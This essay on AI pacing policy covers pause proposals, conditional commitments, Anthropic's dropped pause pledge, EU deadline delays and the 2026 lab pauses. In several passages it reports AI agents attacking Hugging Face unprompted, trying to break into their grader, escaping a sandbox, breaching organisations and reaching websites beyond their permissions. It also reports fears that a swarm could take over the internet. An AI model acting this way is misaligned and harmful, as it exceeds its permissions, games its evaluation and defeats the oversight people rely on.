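In June 2026, Quartz reported, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option" to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that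 they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Because they asked for preparation, people with quite different timelines could sign the letter.

Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with the access of an employee. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a limit on the speed of AI development, and that democratic governments then try to reach an agreement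 with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei, but the governments he needed did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The Chinese reaction had some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and to make sure that a slowdown did not let China overtake the United States. He may be right about the chips, but he was asking China to cooperate on a plan designed to keep it behind, which is close to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared.

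### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts led by Bengio and published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, AI may improve so suddenly that they are unprepared or can no longer prevent harm.

The town with the doubtful dam had the same problem, but its engineers could put numbers on the crack, the flood and the repairs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe. They pointed out that insurers estimate the risk of a fire from past fires, and engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident from how the reactor works, but forecasters who estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have neither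 basis. Narayanan and Kapoor think a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on estimates that reasonable people can reject.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) proposes resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents of any kind. For example, email filters stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. The paper opposes drastic steps such as restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, partly because that would concentrate power and create a single point of failure. It also predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades.

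The record since then is mixed. Employment and output have changed as little as they would have predicted, but AI's abilities have improved faster than most forecasters expected. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both sides, because better defences at Hugging Face would have helped, and so would better control at OpenAI, where the attack started. Resilience also protects least against a catastrophe that people can't recover from, which is what most worries those who want stronger measures.

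In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against waiting for evidence before regulating AI, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems and have little reason to look for bad news. Demands for evidence can also delay regulation, as when tobacco companies called for more research for decades while people went on smoking. The paper therefore recommends that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies document their systems and report accidents.

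Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to monitor failures and pay for research on risks, so the two sides agree more than they seem to. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly proposes requiring companies to publish their test results and regular risk reports, and to hire independent evaluators to review them. California and New York already require some of this. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, adds a condition from another of Amodei's essays, that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be able to find that there isn't any. The two sides disagree mainly about what else to do before the results come in.

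### Actions one would regret

In *Import AI 405* (March 2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists "no regret" actions that are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. They include paying for independent tests, tracking AI's effect on the economy, improving security at AI companies, and building chip factories and power stations. Building chip factories and power stations may not belong on the list, because more chips and electricity also speed up AI, and someone who expects to need a slowdown might regret them.

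Clark thought these steps would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. But the stronger measures would be serious mistakes if powerful AI came late. Extreme security would make AI companies miserable places to work and slow them down, and they might abandon the security measures after a few years. Compulsory testing before release would make releases harder and could provoke a backlash like the one against a Californian AI safety bill in 2024.

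He also worried about publicity. A campaigner can win politicians' attention by dramatising a particular misuse of AI, but if that misuse doesn't happen, they may ignore the next warning. Suppose an official thinks a campaigner is 50% likely to be reliable, and that reliable campaigners' warnings come true 60% of the time and unreliable ones' 20%. After one failed warning, the official should think the campaigner is 33% likely to be reliable, and after a second, 20%. Dramatising a misuse may also give someone the idea of trying it.

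Twenty months later, Amodei asked Congress for compulsory testing, one of the measures that Clark thought people might regret. This looks at least partly like learning, since the case for compulsory testing rested mostly on forecasts in 2025, and by late 2026 agents had attacked real companies. But the time frame of Amodei's warning about the internet ends between March and September 2027. He wrote only that a swarm *could* be capable of this by then, so he would not be proved wrong if nothing happened. Many people will probably forget that qualification and remember only the date, as with *AI 2027*.

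### What a conditional commitment has to state

People who disagree about when radical change will come can still agree on what to do if a particular sign appears. Karnofsky argued for commitments of this kind in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute. In one of his examples, a company promises that if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company will make sure customers can't easily get that help from it, and will delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

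A promise to act only if a specified sign appears can appeal to sceptics because they expect it to cost them little. Suppose the action would cost a company 100 million. An executive who sees a 10% chance that the sign will appear expects to pay 10 million on average. A colleague who sees a 60% chance expects to pay 60 million but also sees more danger to avoid, so both may be willing to sign.

A promise to act if a warning sign appears is easy to make, but people have the strongest reason to change it when the sign appears and they have to keep it. To be worth much, the promise has to state the sign, the test that would detect it, the action that follows and who checks. It also needs a rule for unclear results, since a company that acts only on proof of danger will behave very differently from one that takes precautions until it has ruled danger out.

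Sencer's swine flu plan had none of these, but the AI promises of 2026 have some. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November, outlines principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them, including compulsory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block a model, and a waiting period before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successors. Hours later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes requiring a company to show it has sufficient safeguards each time its models cross a threshold of ability.

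| Promise or proposal | Sign | Action | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Any model stronger than GPT-4 | Stop training | Nobody named | At least six months |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Abilities outrun the company's safeguards | Pause | Mainly Anthropic | Safeguards in place |
| Amodei's proposed law | A model much more capable than earlier ones | Don't use it to improve later models | A government agency | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides |
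| OpenAI's proposed standard | A threshold of ability, measured partly by perplexity | Show that safeguards are sufficient | Left open | Safeguards shown |
| Amodei's promise to stop | Anthropic no longer believes it can build AI safely | Stop | Nobody named | Not stated |

OpenAI's measure, perplexity, records how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities a model gave to each of *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

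(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing between ten equally likely words. The measure is useful because it is a single number that falls as models improve. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify its published figures either, because they come from its internal code, so a rival would have to trust OpenAI to say when it had reached the threshold.

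The last promise in the table comes from a parenthetical remark by Amodei that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains how he would find out whether it can. Without a test, the promise depends entirely on people changing their minds when they have strong reasons not to.

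### How Anthropic's pledge to pause ended

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. The policy worked as intended that time, when it called for extra protection on a product that Anthropic could still sell.

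In version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish plans for its safety work and regular risk reports.

Anthropic said it made the change because its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change.

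The first reason reflects learning, since in 2023 nobody had much experience of testing for such abilities. But unclear tests are a reason to improve the tests, or to treat unclear results as a warning, as Anthropic did in 2025. They don't explain a condition about competitors. Anthropic wrote competitive pressure into the policy itself, so its motive is fairly clear. The new version is arguably more honest, because a company that would never have paused alone was misleading people by promising to. Still, anyone who supported Anthropic or accepted weaker laws because of the pledge got much less than they expected.

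Turning promises into law has its own drawback, because a company that faces penalties for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. California requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a document for that law in addition to its own policy, and he suspects that companies will keep one version for regulators and another for real use.

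### Europe's moving dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set rules that would apply in stages. Bans on a few practices applied first, then duties for general-purpose models. The duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

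Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and the rules were hard to follow without them. The European Commission had first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates, but the final law has only the dates. Dozens of European companies had also asked for a delay, and politicians feared that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

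The officials had learned that they were not ready. Nobody claimed that AI in hiring or exams had turned out to be safer than they had thought in 2024, so the delay is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material, which shows that a revision can also tighten the rules.

The delay may make the next deadline less believable. Suppose a company can prepare in good time for 10 million or in a rush for 14 million, and pays nothing for now if it waits and the deadline moves again. In the short run, waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of another postponement exceeds 29%. If many companies reason this way, few will be ready in December 2027, and lawmakers will again have a practical reason for delay.

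A law with an expiry date lapses unless lawmakers renew it. This protects people against rules made in a hurry, but not reliably. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave 16 of the government's new surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date also helps opponents of a useful safety rule, who only have to prevent a vote to renew it. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to restrictions that would do lasting damage if mistaken than to a duty to report accidents.

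A scheduled review is milder, and it would answer one of Lawfare's objections, that definitions in AI bills may not fit models a few years from now. California's law requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year. Amodei and OpenAI both want limits that can change, but they emphasise opposite directions. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period, while OpenAI expects limits to evolve as confidence in safety grows. The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit would need the power both to tighten the limit and to relax it.

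### The pauses of 2026

After dropping its formal pledge to pause, Anthropic twice held back some of its work within the year, and OpenAI also held back some of its own. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted a little over two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, stopped its outside cyber tests that month and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

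In September OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links this to several security failures. In one, an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot during a training task. In others, agents accessed government websites without permission.

These pauses closely followed evidence, which suggests that OpenAI was learning from it. OpenAI adds that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Other motives probably played some part. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in early September, while Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with his staff, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company with such a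 shortage gives up less by pausing training, because it can use some of the computers to serve customers. OpenAI's safety reason may still be true, but the shortage makes the pause weaker evidence of what the company would do if it had plenty of computing power.

OpenAI had not specified a sign in advance for either pause, and outsiders had no way to check when the second one ended. At the start of December, Webtekno still found it unclear whether the second pause was over. A rival that might have been willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did could not have known whether to keep pausing.

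Anthropic's second delay came in November, when it put off pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. Anthropic told reporters that no particular incident had caused the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay may last longer if the safety work falls short. This makes the delay partly conditional, though Anthropic decides whether the work is sufficient.

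The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some people read Amodei's first essay as marketing. Delaying the next product would be unlikely to impress investors, though they might value a reputation for care. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". That is about a ninth of a year, and he had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Governments can also impose pauses. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials examined its abilities. These pauses were harder for a competitor to exploit because officials acted on similar concerns about both companies.

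### Fourteen days

Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of Amodei's proposed waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The law he proposed would set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes that AI is six generations away from escaping human control, in which case waiting 14 days at each generation would gain 84 days in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would gain 360 to 540 days, or about 1 to 1.5 years, which is in the lower half of the one to two years that Amodei wanted.

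Even 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström admits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait instead of stopping. If the new model would make their work *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets them back by only *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The table gives the total delay over six generations.

| Effect of the new model on research | 14-day waits | 60-day waits | 90-day waits |
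|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| 3 times as fast | 56 days | 240 days | 360 days |
| No progress possible without it | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

The wait slows development most when each new model speeds up research most, which is also when a slowdown would be most useful. Researchers could also use the new model for safety work during the wait, a benefit the table doesn't include. But the 14-day version gains less than three months on any of these assumptions. Anthropic describes it as an experiment and a first small step, and it may be worth having as a test of whether such a rule is workable.

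Häggström objects on moral grounds that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should delay that by any means available, whatever others are doing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual reply, that no laboratory can afford to slow down alone. A better reply doesn't depend on profits. Suppose Anthropic would build a dangerous system in 24 months and OpenAI in 27. If Anthropic delays by a year, the first such system still arrives in 27 months, so the world gains only three months.

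That calculation assumes that nobody reacts. A company that stopped and explained why might persuade its competitor's staff or Congress, and some people who want it to stop are counting on this. Häggström cites a debate in which the writer Scott Alexander opposed stopping alone, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagreed with him. Nobody has tried it, so the size of the effect is a guess. It also depends on the gap between the companies, because a firm that is only weeks ahead gains almost no time by stopping unless it persuades others.

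A conditional promise could avoid some of this problem. Each company could commit to waiting 90 days per model once the others have verifiably agreed to do the same. A company would give up almost nothing if the others refused. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree on how to slow down. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between competitors face legal obstacles and would need the government's support.

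Each company would also have to see what the others were doing, and the evaluators inside the companies are meant to make that possible. Anthropic promised in September to give them the same access as an employee, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Both have let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has shown them everything an employee can see, because the companies also have trade secrets to protect. That reason is understandable, but the companies could have foreseen it in September. The limits on access still leave each company unable to confirm that the other is keeping its word.
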